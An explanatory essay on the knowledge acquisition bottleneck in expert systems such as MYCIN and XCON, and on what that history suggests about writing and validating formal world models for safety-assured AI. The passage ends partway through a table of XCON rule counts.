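# The knowledge acquisition bottleneck in expert systems and what it predicts for formal world models

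## What are the knowledge acquisition bottleneck and formal world models?

The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is the difficulty of putting what specialists know into a form a computer can reason with. Researchers encountered it in the 1960s and 1970s while building expert systems, which are programs that solve specialist problems by applying an inference procedure to a store of encoded expert knowledge. A formal world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its environment, precise enough to use in proofs or computations. Some proposals for making AI systems safe depend on such models, and people with specialist knowledge would have to help write or check them. The builders of expert systems attempted similar work and left a long record of the results.

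### An expert system: MYCIN

The standard example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began in the early 1970s to advise physicians on which antibiotics to give for serious bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book about the project edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, divides the program into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules about infections. The inference procedure, or inference engine, applies them to a patient and contains no medical knowledge.

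The knowledge base grew to about 500 rules. One of them, RULE036, appears in full in van Melle's chapter *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. It concludes that an organism is bacteroides, a kind of gut bacterium, if the organism is gram-negative (one of the two results of a common laboratory staining test), rod-shaped, and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen). The rule has a strength of 0.6. This number is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Its designers based it loosely on probability theory, but it is not a probability. To get the certainty of the conclusion, MYCIN multiplies the certainty of the least certain condition by the strength of the rule. If the laboratory is sure of the stain and the shape but gives "anaerobic" a certainty of only 0.5, the conclusion gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

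MYCIN works backwards through its rules from what it has to find out. To identify an organism, it retrieves every rule that concludes something about identity, including RULE036. RULE036 depends on the organism's oxygen needs, so finding those becomes a subgoal, and MYCIN looks for other rules that can determine them. If no rule can, it asks the physician, and if the physician doesn't know, it ignores RULE036. The physician can also reply WHY to a question to see the rule that prompted it.

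At the start, nobody on the project both knew the medicine and had mastered the programming. The medical knowledge came mainly from Stanley Cohen, a clinical pharmacologist, and Stanton Axline, an infectious disease physician. They were the domain experts, people with specialist knowledge of the subject but usually no training in formal methods. Shortliffe, then a medical student, acted as knowledge engineer, the person who questions the experts and writes a formal version of what they know. Cohen and Axline stated rules at their meetings, and Shortliffe quickly wrote a working program that let them see what followed from those rules.

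The chapter *Knowledge Engineering* in the same book describes the cycle that the work settled into. The expert proposes a new or changed rule, the engineer enters it and reruns old cases to see whether it has broken anything, and the two discuss any problems. The expert then tries new cases until one goes wrong, and the cycle repeats. The builders thought this procedure was simple and effective, but they considered the time it took one of the key problems in building an expert system.

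### Where the "bottleneck" comes from

Edward Feigenbaum, a senior figure in the Stanford group, gave the problem its best-known statement in a 1980 report, *Knowledge Engineering: The Applied Side of Artificial Intelligence*. He held that a program's power comes mostly from the knowledge it contains and only secondarily from its method of inference. But much of a specialist's knowledge is heuristic, made up of good guesses and good practice that no textbook records, so knowledge engineers had to extract it by hand from one expert after another. Feigenbaum considered this far too slow and expensive for applied AI to matter, and called knowledge acquisition the field's critical bottleneck.

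Vlaanderen observed in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems* (1990) that articles on the subject usually quoted either Feigenbaum's 1977 conference paper, *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, or a 1983 textbook. *Elenchus* (2026), a paper on building knowledge bases through structured dialogue, still credits the 1977 paper with identifying the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", but that exact phrase does not appear in it. The word "bottleneck" occurs once, in the history of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that inferred rules of chemical analysis from laboratory data. Feigenbaum wrote that one reason for starting that project was the recognition that acquiring domain knowledge was "the bottleneck problem" in building applied systems.

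So the 1977 paper can fairly be cited for the idea, but not for the wording. It contains the premises, including the claim that experts know more than they realize, but it doesn't emphasize knowledge acquisition. Its closing list of problems facing knowledge engineers includes poor hardware, systems that are hard to export to users, too little reusable software, too few trained people, and unreliable funding. Knowledge acquisition is missing from that list but appears on the corresponding list of 1980.

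*Knowledge Engineering* traces the experience behind the term to DENDRAL, a program begun in 1965 that worked out the structure of organic molecules. In the earliest version, the programmers wrote the atomic weight of carbon into the body of a function, so every new element or isotope meant changing the program. Moving such facts into separate tables made new ones trivial to add. The group concluded that knowledge should be kept separate from the code that uses it, and MYCIN was partly a test of whether this would make knowledge easier to acquire. The builders reported that it did, though less than they had hoped.

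The 1977 paper also opens with a case in which acquisition was fast. PUFF was a program for interpreting lung function tests. Its builders replaced MYCIN's rules about infections with 55 rules about lungs, which they had worked out with one specialist using 100 patient cases. According to Feigenbaum, this took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than ten weeks of the engineers'. On 150 further cases, the program agreed with the expert roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly one counted agreement. PUFF had a narrow task, took most of its input from instrument measurements, and used an existing inference engine. This is one early result from the group that built the program, but it shows that the effort acquisition took varied a great deal between domains.

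### Five stages inside one word

"Bottleneck" suggests a single narrow place. Knowledge acquisition is in fact the whole process of obtaining, organising, encoding and maintaining the contents of a knowledge base, and it can go wrong at several points. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) separates two of them: experts often could not put into words the tacit knowledge behind their judgements, and where they could, turning the words into formal rules still took long collaboration. A finer division is more useful for comparing projects:

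1. Eliciting is drawing the knowledge out of people, by interview, observation or structured tasks. Cohen and Axline telling Shortliffe which findings point to which organism is elicitation.
2. Organising is deciding what kinds of things the domain contains and how they are related. Written down formally, the result is an ontology. MYCIN's was small: patients have cultures, organisms grow from cultures, and each organism has a stain, a shape and so on.
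3. Encoding is writing the knowledge in the formal language. In an early version of MYCIN a user could type that an organism was "a gram negative rod"; the program split this into one condition about stain and another about shape, and printed the result for approval.
4. Validating is checking that what the engineer has encoded matches the world and what the expert meant. For MYCIN this mostly meant running cases and having experts look at the advice.
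5. Maintaining is keeping the knowledge base correct as medicine, or whatever the subject is, changes, and doing so without upsetting the parts that already work.

The 1983 textbook uses a different scheme. As Vlaanderen summarises it, the stages are identification, conceptualisation, formalisation, implementation and testing, and the builders question the expert throughout. Those stages end with a refined and tested system. The scheme here lists maintenance separately because a knowledge base that is right when its builders finish it can be wrong two years later.

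MYCIN's builders found organising the knowledge the hardest part. The words an expert uses to explain the field to a newcomer are usually too coarse for solving real problems, so the expert and engineer had to construct a better vocabulary together. *Knowledge Engineering* reports that once they had one, they could fill in the rules fairly quickly, and that a long period of testing and refinement followed. Shaw and Gaines (1996) go further in *Requirements Acquisition*, arguing that the knowledge these sessions produce often did not exist in the expert's head beforehand. "Transfer" is therefore a misleading word for the process, because the two people are building a model.

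The stages also overlap. Some experts wanted to see similar rules before choosing a certainty factor, since it is hard to decide whether evidence deserves 0.6 or 0.7 without a comparison. Sometimes they also had to understand how MYCIN would use a rule in order to write it properly. The Stanford group had wrongly assumed that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the old ones or learning how the inference procedure worked. A decision that looks like encoding therefore depends on everything already in the knowledge base. Maintenance has the same difficulty, since each later change has to fit the rules around it.

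A tool that speeds up encoding knowledge will do little for a project that is stuck on organising it, and may make matters worse by producing more rules than anyone has time to validate.

### A formal world model: the tank

Suppose a computer controls the valve that fills a water tank, and the tank overflows above 100 litres. Let *x*ₜ be the amount of water at minute *t*, and let *u*ₜ be 1 if the computer orders the valve open for the next minute and 0 if it orders it shut. A formal world model of this small environment can be one line:

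*x*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *x*ₜ + 5*u*ₜ

An open valve adds at most 5 litres a minute, and the level never rises while the valve is shut. The safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects on the world are acceptable, is that *x*ₜ ≤ 100 at every minute. The controller orders the valve open when the level is 90 or less and shut otherwise.

The proof starts with a level of at most 100 and considers two cases. If the level is above 90, the valve is shut and the level cannot rise, so it stays at or below 100. If the level is 90 or less, it rises by at most 5 over the next minute, to at most 95. The level is therefore still within the limit a minute later, and repeating the argument shows that it always will be, provided it started within the limit.

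Proving that the controller keeps the floor dry requires a world model. The controller's code refers to a sensor reading and a valve command, but whether the floor gets wet depends on what water does when the valve moves. Analyzing the code can't supply that information, so someone has to state it as a premise. The same is true of an AI system whose actions affect a hospital or a power grid, which is why the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, a 2024 proposal for AI systems with mathematical assurances of safety, requires a world model as one of its components.

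The premise can be false. Suppose the real valve keeps passing water for two minutes after it is ordered to shut. The controller opens the valve at 90 litres, and the level reaches 95. It then orders the valve shut, but the level rises to 100 and then 105, and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a valve that shuts faster than the real one.

Verification is checking that a system satisfies its specification, relative to a model. The two-step argument above does this, and a computer can check it. Validation is checking that the model and the specification match the world and what people intended. For the tank, this would mean finding out how quickly the valve closes, whether rain can get in, and whether the owners care about anything besides overflow, since a tank that stands empty all year also satisfies the specification.

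Shaw and Gaines locate the problem in the step between an expert's description and a formal specification. Experts can validate a description they understand, and engineers can verify a program against a formal specification, but these are rarely the same document. For example, a plant engineer will readily agree that "the valve shuts when told to". It is harder to tell whether that sentence justifies an equation in which inflow stops at once, and the person who knows about valves may not be able to read equations.

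### Encoding judgement and encoding the world

The tank model and RULE036 are both formal, and both need a specialist, but they describe different things. RULE036 records what an infectious disease physician would conclude from certain findings, and how strongly. It leaves out how the bacterium lives and why it stains as it does. The tank model describes what the water can do and includes no judgment about what anyone should conclude. Most expert systems recorded experts' conclusions, as RULE036 does. William Clancey, in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, described MYCIN's links between findings and diagnoses as a "proceduralized form of underlying disease models". The program did not contain the disease models themselves, although justifying its rules would require them.

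The line between expert systems and formal world models is not sharp. Clancey later wrote, in a passage that Shaw and Gaines quote, that expert systems "contain qualitative world models", since they describe causes, parts and kinds of things. DENDRAL comes closer to a world model. Its rules came partly from experts, but they were about molecules, and stated which chemical bonds break inside a mass spectrometer, an instrument that fragments molecules and measures the pieces. The program used these rules to predict the measurements that each candidate molecule would produce, and compared the predictions with the real data.

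The distinction changes what counts as a good test. In a preliminary evaluation of MYCIN, a panel of experts compared its decisions with their own, and in 90 per cent of the cases a majority rated them the same or as good. Agreement with experts is a sensible measure for a program meant to reproduce specialist judgement, but it is a weaker test of a world model, because a whole panel of engineers can agree that the valve closes instantly and be wrong. Mistakes also have wider consequences in a safety proof, where a false premise about the valve removes the guarantee for every run of the controller that depends on it. A poor rule in MYCIN might spoil the advice in the cases where it applied, but a physician still decided whether to follow that advice.

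## Why could experts not simply state what they know?

Specialists did state a good deal of what they knew, as MYCIN's rules show. This section explains why the rules took so long to obtain, left so much out and needed so much repair.

Researchers have offered four main explanations. Expert knowledge may be tacit, and so hard to put into words. Experts may no longer go through the reasoning behind what they do. They may describe their own thinking wrongly. Or the knowledge may not exist in the form a program needs until an expert and an engineer construct it. Asking experts better questions would help with only some of these problems.

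### The tetracycline rule

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. The rule omitted the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found such gaps when he tried to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students and the program could show students its rules but not justify them.

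The omission does no harm for ordinary patients. But if a child is dying and no other drug will work, a physician who knows that the rule protects teeth can decide that stained teeth are acceptable. A program that has only the prohibition has no basis for making that exception.

Rules like this are often called compiled knowledge, by analogy with a compiler, which turns readable source code into a faster but more opaque program. Clancey accepted the term but added that the physicians had not worked through the steps and then deleted them. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify the rules they followed, they very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously took. The link between the drug and the teeth is the same for every child, so physicians don't have to think about it when treating a patient.

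The reasons behind a compiled rule can sometimes be recovered. One MYCIN rule was a complicated table that related five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid to four types of meningitis. An expert summed up its main point in one sentence, saying that low protein suggests a virus and high protein suggests bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. The more general principle behind this is that infection of the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production.

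The reason recovered for an expert's rule may also be false. Medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biological research later discredited this explanation, but the sign is still useful. An expert can therefore know a reliable association but be wrong about its mechanism. Such a mistake did little damage in MYCIN, but a formal world model would include the mistaken mechanism among its premises.

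Some knowledge was left out even though experts could have stated it. MYCIN's rules checked that a patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism, because the rule writers assumed that children are not alcoholics. Anyone on the project could have explained this, but the rule language had no way to label the connection between age and alcoholism. The knowledge base did not even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

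When Clancey considered rewriting the rules around the causal process of infection, he saw that physicians often cannot observe the intermediate steps, such as how an organism entered the body, and work them out only after making the diagnosis. A causal model is good for checking that a diagnosis makes sense but often poor for reaching one. An engineer who has collected a physician's shortcuts therefore still has to ask for the model of the disease.

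### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) explains that a cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall along a curve that depends on the angle of lean and the speed. Few cyclists know the formula for this curve, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

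Knowledge that is tacit for one person can still be described formally by another. A champion cyclist may be unable to explain balance, but Polanyi could write down the formula for it. Someone who wants a model of how bicycles move can therefore ask a physicist. Reproducing the cyclist's skill, which is closer to what most expert systems attempted, is harder when the cyclist can't explain it.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that people follow rules as beginners but stop once they have enough experience to simply see what a situation calls for. On this view, elicitation fails because experts' judgments no longer come from rules. A knowledge engineer who presses an expert for rules gets the ones the expert learned as a beginner and no longer uses.

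MYCIN's evaluation counts against the strong form of this claim, since rules obtained from experts produced advice that other experts mostly rated as highly as their own. But the task was narrow, and the evaluators judged decisions on selected cases. Michie (1985) reported in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* that, in tests at his Edinburgh laboratory, experts were less able to explain a skill the more complex it was, and that they stopped being able to explain it surprisingly early. That would fit both MYCIN's success and the trouble elsewhere, but the article gives no figures for the tests.

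Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thought much of the missing knowledge belonged to communities. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. Published papers were not enough, and every laboratory that succeeded had contact with someone who had already built one. Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it goes unstated. People leave some things unsaid because they don't realise the listener doesn't know them, or because they want to keep them secret. Bodily skills, such as cycling, are hard to convey in words because of how bodies and brains work. Other knowledge, such as how to use a language properly, belongs to a community and changes with it. Collins thought a person could acquire this third kind only by taking part in the community.

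This division is useful because each part needs a different remedy. Longer contact and better questions should recover what the laser builders forgot to mention, but they will not capture a practice that keeps changing after the interview ends.

### Whether people can report their own reasoning

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have little access to the causes of their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. When asked for reasons, people seem to give plausible ones, whether or not those reasons affected their judgement.

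K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the reliability of a report depends on what people are asked and when. People who think aloud while solving a problem report information they are attending to at that moment. If they explain afterwards why they did something, they have to reconstruct their reasons and may draw on general theories about how people behave. Ericsson and Simon thought that reports made during the task were usable evidence and that later explanations were much less so.

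Their reply helps the knowledge engineer less than it might seem to. A running report can be accurate and still omit compiled knowledge, because the expert no longer attends to it. Nisbett and Wilson's results also cast doubt on answers to the question an engineer most wants to ask, "Why did you conclude that?" But specialists are better placed to explain their reasoning than people choosing stockings, because they learn a shared technical vocabulary and colleagues can challenge their reasons.

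### Interviews, protocols, cards and grids

Engineers developed several techniques to get round these problems, most commonly the interview. Heatherton and Vikan (1990), in *An Introduction to Expert Systems and Knowledge Acquisition Techniques*, recommend interviews for getting to know a field but warn that experts often struggle to say how they solve problems. Another technique was the think-aloud protocol, in which the expert talks continuously while working on a real or simulated case. The engineer prompts the expert but asks no specific questions. Turning the transcript into rules takes a long time, and talking may change how the expert works.

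Other techniques avoid asking for rules. In card sorting, the engineer writes the names of objects in the domain on cards, and the expert sorts them into piles, says what the cards in each pile have in common, and sorts them again on a different basis. With a laddered grid, the engineer builds a hierarchy by asking the expert what kinds of a thing there are and what larger class it belongs to.

The repertory grid comes from the psychologist George Kelly, who devised it in the 1950s to find out how people draw distinctions. Suppose an engineer wants to tell four soybean diseases apart. The engineer names three of them, downy mildew, powdery mildew and brown spot, and asks how two are alike and different from the third. The expert says that the mildews leave a visible growth on the leaves and brown spot does not. This distinction becomes a scale, and the expert rates all four diseases on it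 from 1 to 5. Further comparisons produce more scales. With ratings invented for illustration, the grid might look like this:

| Scale | Downy mildew | Powdery mildew | Brown spot | Purple seed stain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth on leaves (1) to none (5) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Wet weather (1) to dry weather (5) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Seed damaged (1) to seed sound (5) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

A program can now search for ratings that single out one disease. Both mildews have a 1 for growth, but only powdery mildew has a 5 for weather. The program therefore writes a rule that the expert never had to state: IF there is growth on the leaves AND the weather has been dry, THEN the disease is powdery mildew.

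The program can also compare rows. The only dry-weather disease in the grid leaves the seed sound, so the program may propose that dry weather implies sound seed, but this association is an accident of choosing these four diseases. Nwana, Paton and colleagues (1991), in *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems*, found that the associations produced by ETS, a program that automated the technique, were often spurious in the same way. ETS also handled causes and procedures poorly, which do not fit naturally into a table of ratings.

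*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) gives a rule for powdery mildew, obtained from plant pathologists, that relies mainly on growth on the upper surface of the leaf and treats dry weather as supporting evidence. Downy mildew grows on the lower surface. Even the useful rule is weak here, because the grid above has no comparison that separates the two mildews. The method draws out distinctions that experts might not volunteer, but someone still has to choose the right things to compare.

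### Which technique works best?

Controlled comparisons of elicitation techniques were rare. In *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (1990), Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues tested structured interviews, think-aloud protocols, card sorts and laddered grids on classification tasks in two domains, with eight experts in each. Think-aloud protocols were the least efficient, despite their popularity. The technique that yields the most trustworthy reports, by Ericsson and Simon's account, may therefore still yield little usable knowledge for the hours it takes.

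Sixteen experts are a small sample, and cards and grids suit classification because they ask people to group things. The result might not hold for a task such as running a power station, where the order of actions matters. Nwana and colleagues cite earlier work by Burton's group, which found that a technique's value depends on the type of knowledge, the task and the expert's psychology. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the available methods, also concluded that none was best in all cases.

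The rules also depend partly on the engineer, since a transcript does not determine which rules an engineer will write. As a precaution, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, had two knowledge engineers independently extract rules from the same transcripts of experts on lighting for industrial inspection. UK developers in one survey likewise said their main difficulty was organising what experts had told them.

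### Asking for examples: the soybean study

Experts who cannot state good rules may still make good decisions. An engineer can then collect the decisions and have a program find rules that reproduce them, which is called rule induction. Michalski and Chilausky published the best-known test of this idea in 1980. They compared rules based on what plant pathologists said about diagnosing soybean diseases with rules that a program induced from several hundred diagnosed cases. Michalski and colleagues give these results for 340 cases:

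| | Rules from experts' statements | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases suggested | 2.90 | 2.64 |

Michie describes an earlier test, from 1976, on 376 new cases. The rules of Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in soybean diseases, were right 83 per cent of the time, and the rules induced by machine were right more than 99 per cent of the time. Jacobsen revised his rules with the help of the computer and reached 93 per cent, then adopted the machine's rules for his own reference.

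These figures do not show that the program had more knowledge than the experts. It learned from diagnoses made by pathologists, so both sets of rules drew on expert judgement. The study does suggest that experts decide better than they explain, so the Dreyfus brothers could fairly cite it. But Jacobsen closed ten of the roughly sixteen points between his first rules and the program's by revising his rules and seeing how they performed. He was therefore able to state much of what his first attempt had left out.

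The comparison also tested how the researchers encoded the experts' statements. They assumed that the important signs of a disease should carry 80 per cent of the score and the supporting signs 20 per cent, and then averaged the signs within each group. This formula could distort what the pathologists meant and so produce errors that were not theirs. For downy mildew, growth on the lower leaf surface was one of seven important signs, and according to the paper, if any important sign is missing, the disease is probably something else. In the paper's worked example, the growth is on the upper surface. Six of the seven important signs and one of the two supporting signs are present, so the score is 0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 1/2, or about 0.79, which is high enough for the program to list downy mildew as an alternative diagnosis.

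There may also have been simpler mistakes. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992), sent to the keepers of a public copy of the data, passes on 1991 notes by Marion Edwards. She found that the expert rule for one root disease required below-normal rainfall, but in the public copy all ten cases of that disease had above-normal rainfall. For a leaf disease, the expert and induced rules gave opposite conditions on rainfall, and two versions of the data supported different rules. Edwards could not reproduce the published results for some of the expert rules, though her file probably differed from the original. Her notes don't overturn the study, but they make it unsafe to treat the whole 26-percentage-point gap as a measure of what experts cannot say.

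The accuracy figures do not show how the induced rules would perform on diseases outside the training cases. One rule could diagnose purple seed stain from normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, without requiring the seeds to be purple. Presumably no other disease in the training cases fitted that description, but the rule could easily misdiagnose a disease from outside them. Like MYCIN's rules, it also leaves out how the disease develops.

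Brian Bloomfield, a critic of rule induction, asked why experts who could not explain their decisions should be any better at choosing examples to learn from. Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, answered that in practice experts regularly were better at choosing examples, and cited the soybean results. They conceded that the method could not find a good rule if nobody had supplied the relevant variables. Michie was a director of the company that supplied the induction software under discussion, as the article discloses. The soybean data reasonably support their practical claim, at least for diagnosis with plenty of past cases. Induction needs those cases and cannot learn from events that have not happened yet.

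### Building a model together

Shaw and Gaines gave the remaining explanation, that the expert and the engineer build a model together. KADS, a European method for building expert systems that came largely from the University of Amsterdam, turned this view into a procedure. According to Nwana and colleagues, an engineer using KADS should interpret what experts say as data rather than turn an interview directly into rules. The engineer describes the domain, the kinds of inference people make in it, the tasks those inferences serve, and the strategy for choosing among them. To help with this, KADS includes reusable templates for common types of problem, such as diagnosis.

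The evidence for the templates is mixed. Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, describes an experiment by Corbridge and colleagues in which people looked through transcripts for 304 pieces of knowledge about 20 respiratory disorders. People with the KADS template for diagnosis did no better than people with a template so vague that it should have been useless. In another study that Menzies reviews, by Marques and colleagues, reusable components cut development time from between 63 and 250 days to between 1 and 17, but the study did not control well for differences in the systems people built.

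The modelling view could be right even if a template fails. Better evidence for the view comes from a study by Mildred Shaw, also described by Menzies, in which geologists built knowledge bases for the same domain and reviewed them twelve weeks later. They did not fully understand or agree with their own work, and one of them understood only about three-fifths of hers. They disagreed far more with each other, and one geologist agreed with only 8.3 per cent of a colleague's knowledge base. If the knowledge bases had been copies of something stable in each expert's head, the geologists should have recognised their own. But the same result could occur if people are bad at reporting their thinking, and the study cannot show which explanation is right.

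Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who began fieldwork in AI laboratories in the 1980s, attributed part of the problem to the engineers. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she reported that they tended to treat knowledge as something in one person's head, explicit enough for them to extract by interview. They seldom watched experts at work, although what people do often differs from what they say they do. In her account, the engineers missed some knowledge because it did not fit their idea of what knowledge was. Her fieldwork can show that this idea was common in the laboratories she studied, but not how much time a different approach would have saved.

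Clancey came to a similar view of his own project. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) he recalled labelling his printout of MYCIN's rules "What Mycin Knows", and suggested that a better label would have been "Our representations" of what the physicians knew. The team had thought it was passing knowledge from experts to users without adding anything. He now thought the computer scientists had been taking part in medical science by formulating new concepts and causal models.

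This makes an expert's approval of a knowledge base weaker evidence that it is correct, because the expert is judging a newly constructed theory and may never have had to think about some of its claims before. Clancey wrote that if he were starting again, he would give MYCIN to medical students and challenge them to find cases in the clinic where it failed, and to explain why.

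## What stalled expert systems in practice?

People who built expert systems often blamed their troubles on problems other than the difficulty of getting enough knowledge out of experts, which is the usual explanation for why the systems failed. Experts do leave things out and explain themselves badly, but companies still built many expert systems. Some builders found it harder to organise the experts' knowledge than to obtain it. Others blamed the cost of keeping large knowledge bases up to date, programs that failed without warning outside their intended scope, poor connections to other software, or managers who lost interest.

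### How far did they stall?

A 1985 forecast projected that expert-system sales would rise from $74 million that year to $810 million in 1990. Gaines (2000) reprinted it in *Knowledge Science and Technology* and remarked that the projected growth did not seem to have happened. A well-known catalogue of expert-system tools listed more than 60 products, but most of the companies behind them no longer existed. Teknowledge, a 1981 spin-off from the Stanford group, had survived with about 50 employees.

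Feigenbaum had made the bottleneck famous, but his *Tiger in a Cage* (1993) did not blame it for companies' slow adoption of expert systems after the first enthusiasts. He compared the technology, which by his account sped up professional work by factors of ten to several hundred, to a caged tiger, and wrote that "we do not yet understand what the bars of the cage are made of". He asked whether the technology had a basic flaw that did not show in the best systems, or whether knowledge-based systems were unusually hard to transfer into companies. Feigenbaum had been involved with two firms that sold the technology, so his admission that adoption had disappointed is more persuasive than his list of benefits.

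Gaines thought much of the technology had become ordinary software. By 2000, for example, business software commonly had a separate layer of "business rules" that managers could read and change, and some of the tools for writing them had begun as expert-system products. Gaines credited Donald Michie with the observation that people stop calling a program intelligent once they understand how it works. Reid Smith, who had worked on expert systems at the oil-services company Schlumberger, similarly said at a meeting of pioneers recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) that authors had stopped discussing expert systems because everybody used them, just as they didn't mention writing a program in Fortran.

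Some systems did last. Gaines quotes an account from the drug company Eli Lilly, where an expert system took over the monitoring of fermentation tanks from a specialist and freed 40 hours of his time a month. Online training and the web also met some of the demand that expert systems were built for, because companies could train more people and find human experts more easily. Judging expert systems against the market forecasts therefore exaggerates their failure. They worked in many narrow jobs, but they spread slowly and never became the large industry that investors expected.

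### What developers said about elicitation

Most of the British developers who answered a 1989 survey by O'Neill and Morris named organising the knowledge as their main difficulty. According to Nwana and colleagues, they also had trouble representing it in the program, but did not regard getting it from the expert as a problem in itself. Nwana and colleagues call the survey comprehensive but give no sample size or percentages, so the size of the majority is unclear.

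They add a comparison with programs that apply legislation, where the knowledge is already on paper and the engineer can begin without interviewing anyone. The engineer still has to decide what kinds of things the law deals with and how its provisions fit together. Developers of these programs met the same difficulty, which better interviews would not have solved.

Cullen and Bryman asked in the title of a 1988 paper whether it was time to reassess the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Alex d'Agapeyeff, whose company Expertech sold expert-system software for personal computers, thought researchers had badly exaggerated the difficulty. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, he drew on about 2,000 knowledge bases that Expertech and its customers had built with one family of software. He could not understand where the idea that experts were inarticulate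 and easily bored had come from. In his experience, a confident expert with adequate prompting would exhaust any knowledge engineer.

D'Agapeyeff doubted that unprompted interviews were a good way to get rules. His engineers drafted a few rules themselves, since people find it easier to criticise a rule than to invent one, and ran the program on a case in front of the expert. When it made a mistake, the expert would often produce a new rule on the spot, sometimes involving factors the engineer had never heard of. The cycle then repeated, as it had with MYCIN. In one early experiment, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing rules for diagnosing four routine conditions. By the end they could agree on draft knowledge bases, though these were far from complete.

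The figure of 2,000 counts knowledge bases, some of them unfinished, and a single application could contain many. The Finnish bank OKO used 25, with about 3,000 rules in total, in one system for assessing loans to farmers. D'Agapeyeff had tools to sell, and he acknowledged that the evidence for the knowledge bases' success was mainly anecdotal. He also considered it a separate and substantial job to make a knowledge base complete enough for its purpose. On one project, an engineer first learned that "blue widgets" existed from a chance remark in the last stages of the work, so experts can evidently talk freely for weeks without mentioning a whole category of object.

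An earlier survey, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins's *Expert systems in UK business*, gives a simpler reason why elicitation seemed so manageable. It found that companies avoided projects if the expertise looked hard to elicit, because there were always simpler tasks to choose from. The survey drew on visits to 15 organisations, ten that used expert systems and five service companies such as consultancies. The sample was deliberately unrepresentative, because D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins chose organisations likely to have interesting experience.

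Finding faults in office telephones was a suitable task for an expert system, as British Telecom's program shows. Two knowledge engineers interviewed one expert seven times, and the project took less than ten days of the expert's time. The engineer who built the program had never built an expert system before, but finished in 14 weeks. Three repair centres used the program, which had 270 rules. It located some faults that nobody had explicitly entered, because its rules followed a sound general procedure for tracing faults through a circuit.

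These reports show that elicitation was manageable in the domains companies selected, but they cannot show how it would have gone in the domains companies avoided. They also don't show that academic research on elicitation helped. *The problem of knowledge elicitation*, an editorial published with d'Agapeyeff's article, says it was very unclear whether industry used that research at all.

### XCON and the cost of maintenance

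The best-documented case of maintenance is XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to check orders for its VAX computers. Customers chose from a long list of components, so an order might leave out a necessary cable or combine parts that would not work together. Before XCON, technical editors checked each order and wrote instructions for assembling the machine. Digital had failed three times to automate this work with conventional programming before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began building an expert system for it in 1978.

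McDermott called the program R1, and Digital later renamed it XCON. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that it identified what was missing from an order, made the necessary substitutions and additions, and drew diagrams showing how the 90 or so components of a typical system fit together. Digital's factories began using it regularly in January 1980.

*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives a simplified example of an XCON rule: if the program is placing modules in a cabinet and has decided which module to try next, it should start checking whether there is enough panel space for another part. The rule's conditions include the stage the program has reached as well as the hardware, so whether the rule applies depends on what other rules have already done.

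Experts supplied the exceptions by looking at mistakes, much as d'Agapeyeff's experts did. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history that relies on papers by McDermott and his colleague Judith Bachant, describes a test in late 1979 in which six experts examined the program's output for 50 orders. They spent one to two hours on each order. The developers then corrected the rules and ran the orders again. The experts could not always think of exceptional cases when asked, but they recognised them when they saw a faulty layout.

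The program was useful after about a year of work and then kept growing. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit) describes its first years from inside Digital, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports its size seven years on.

| Date | Rules | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979, demonstration version | about 250 | KubeDojo |
| 1980, version delivered to Digital | about 750 | Polit |
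| About a year later, when Digital's staff took over | about 1,000 | Polit |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

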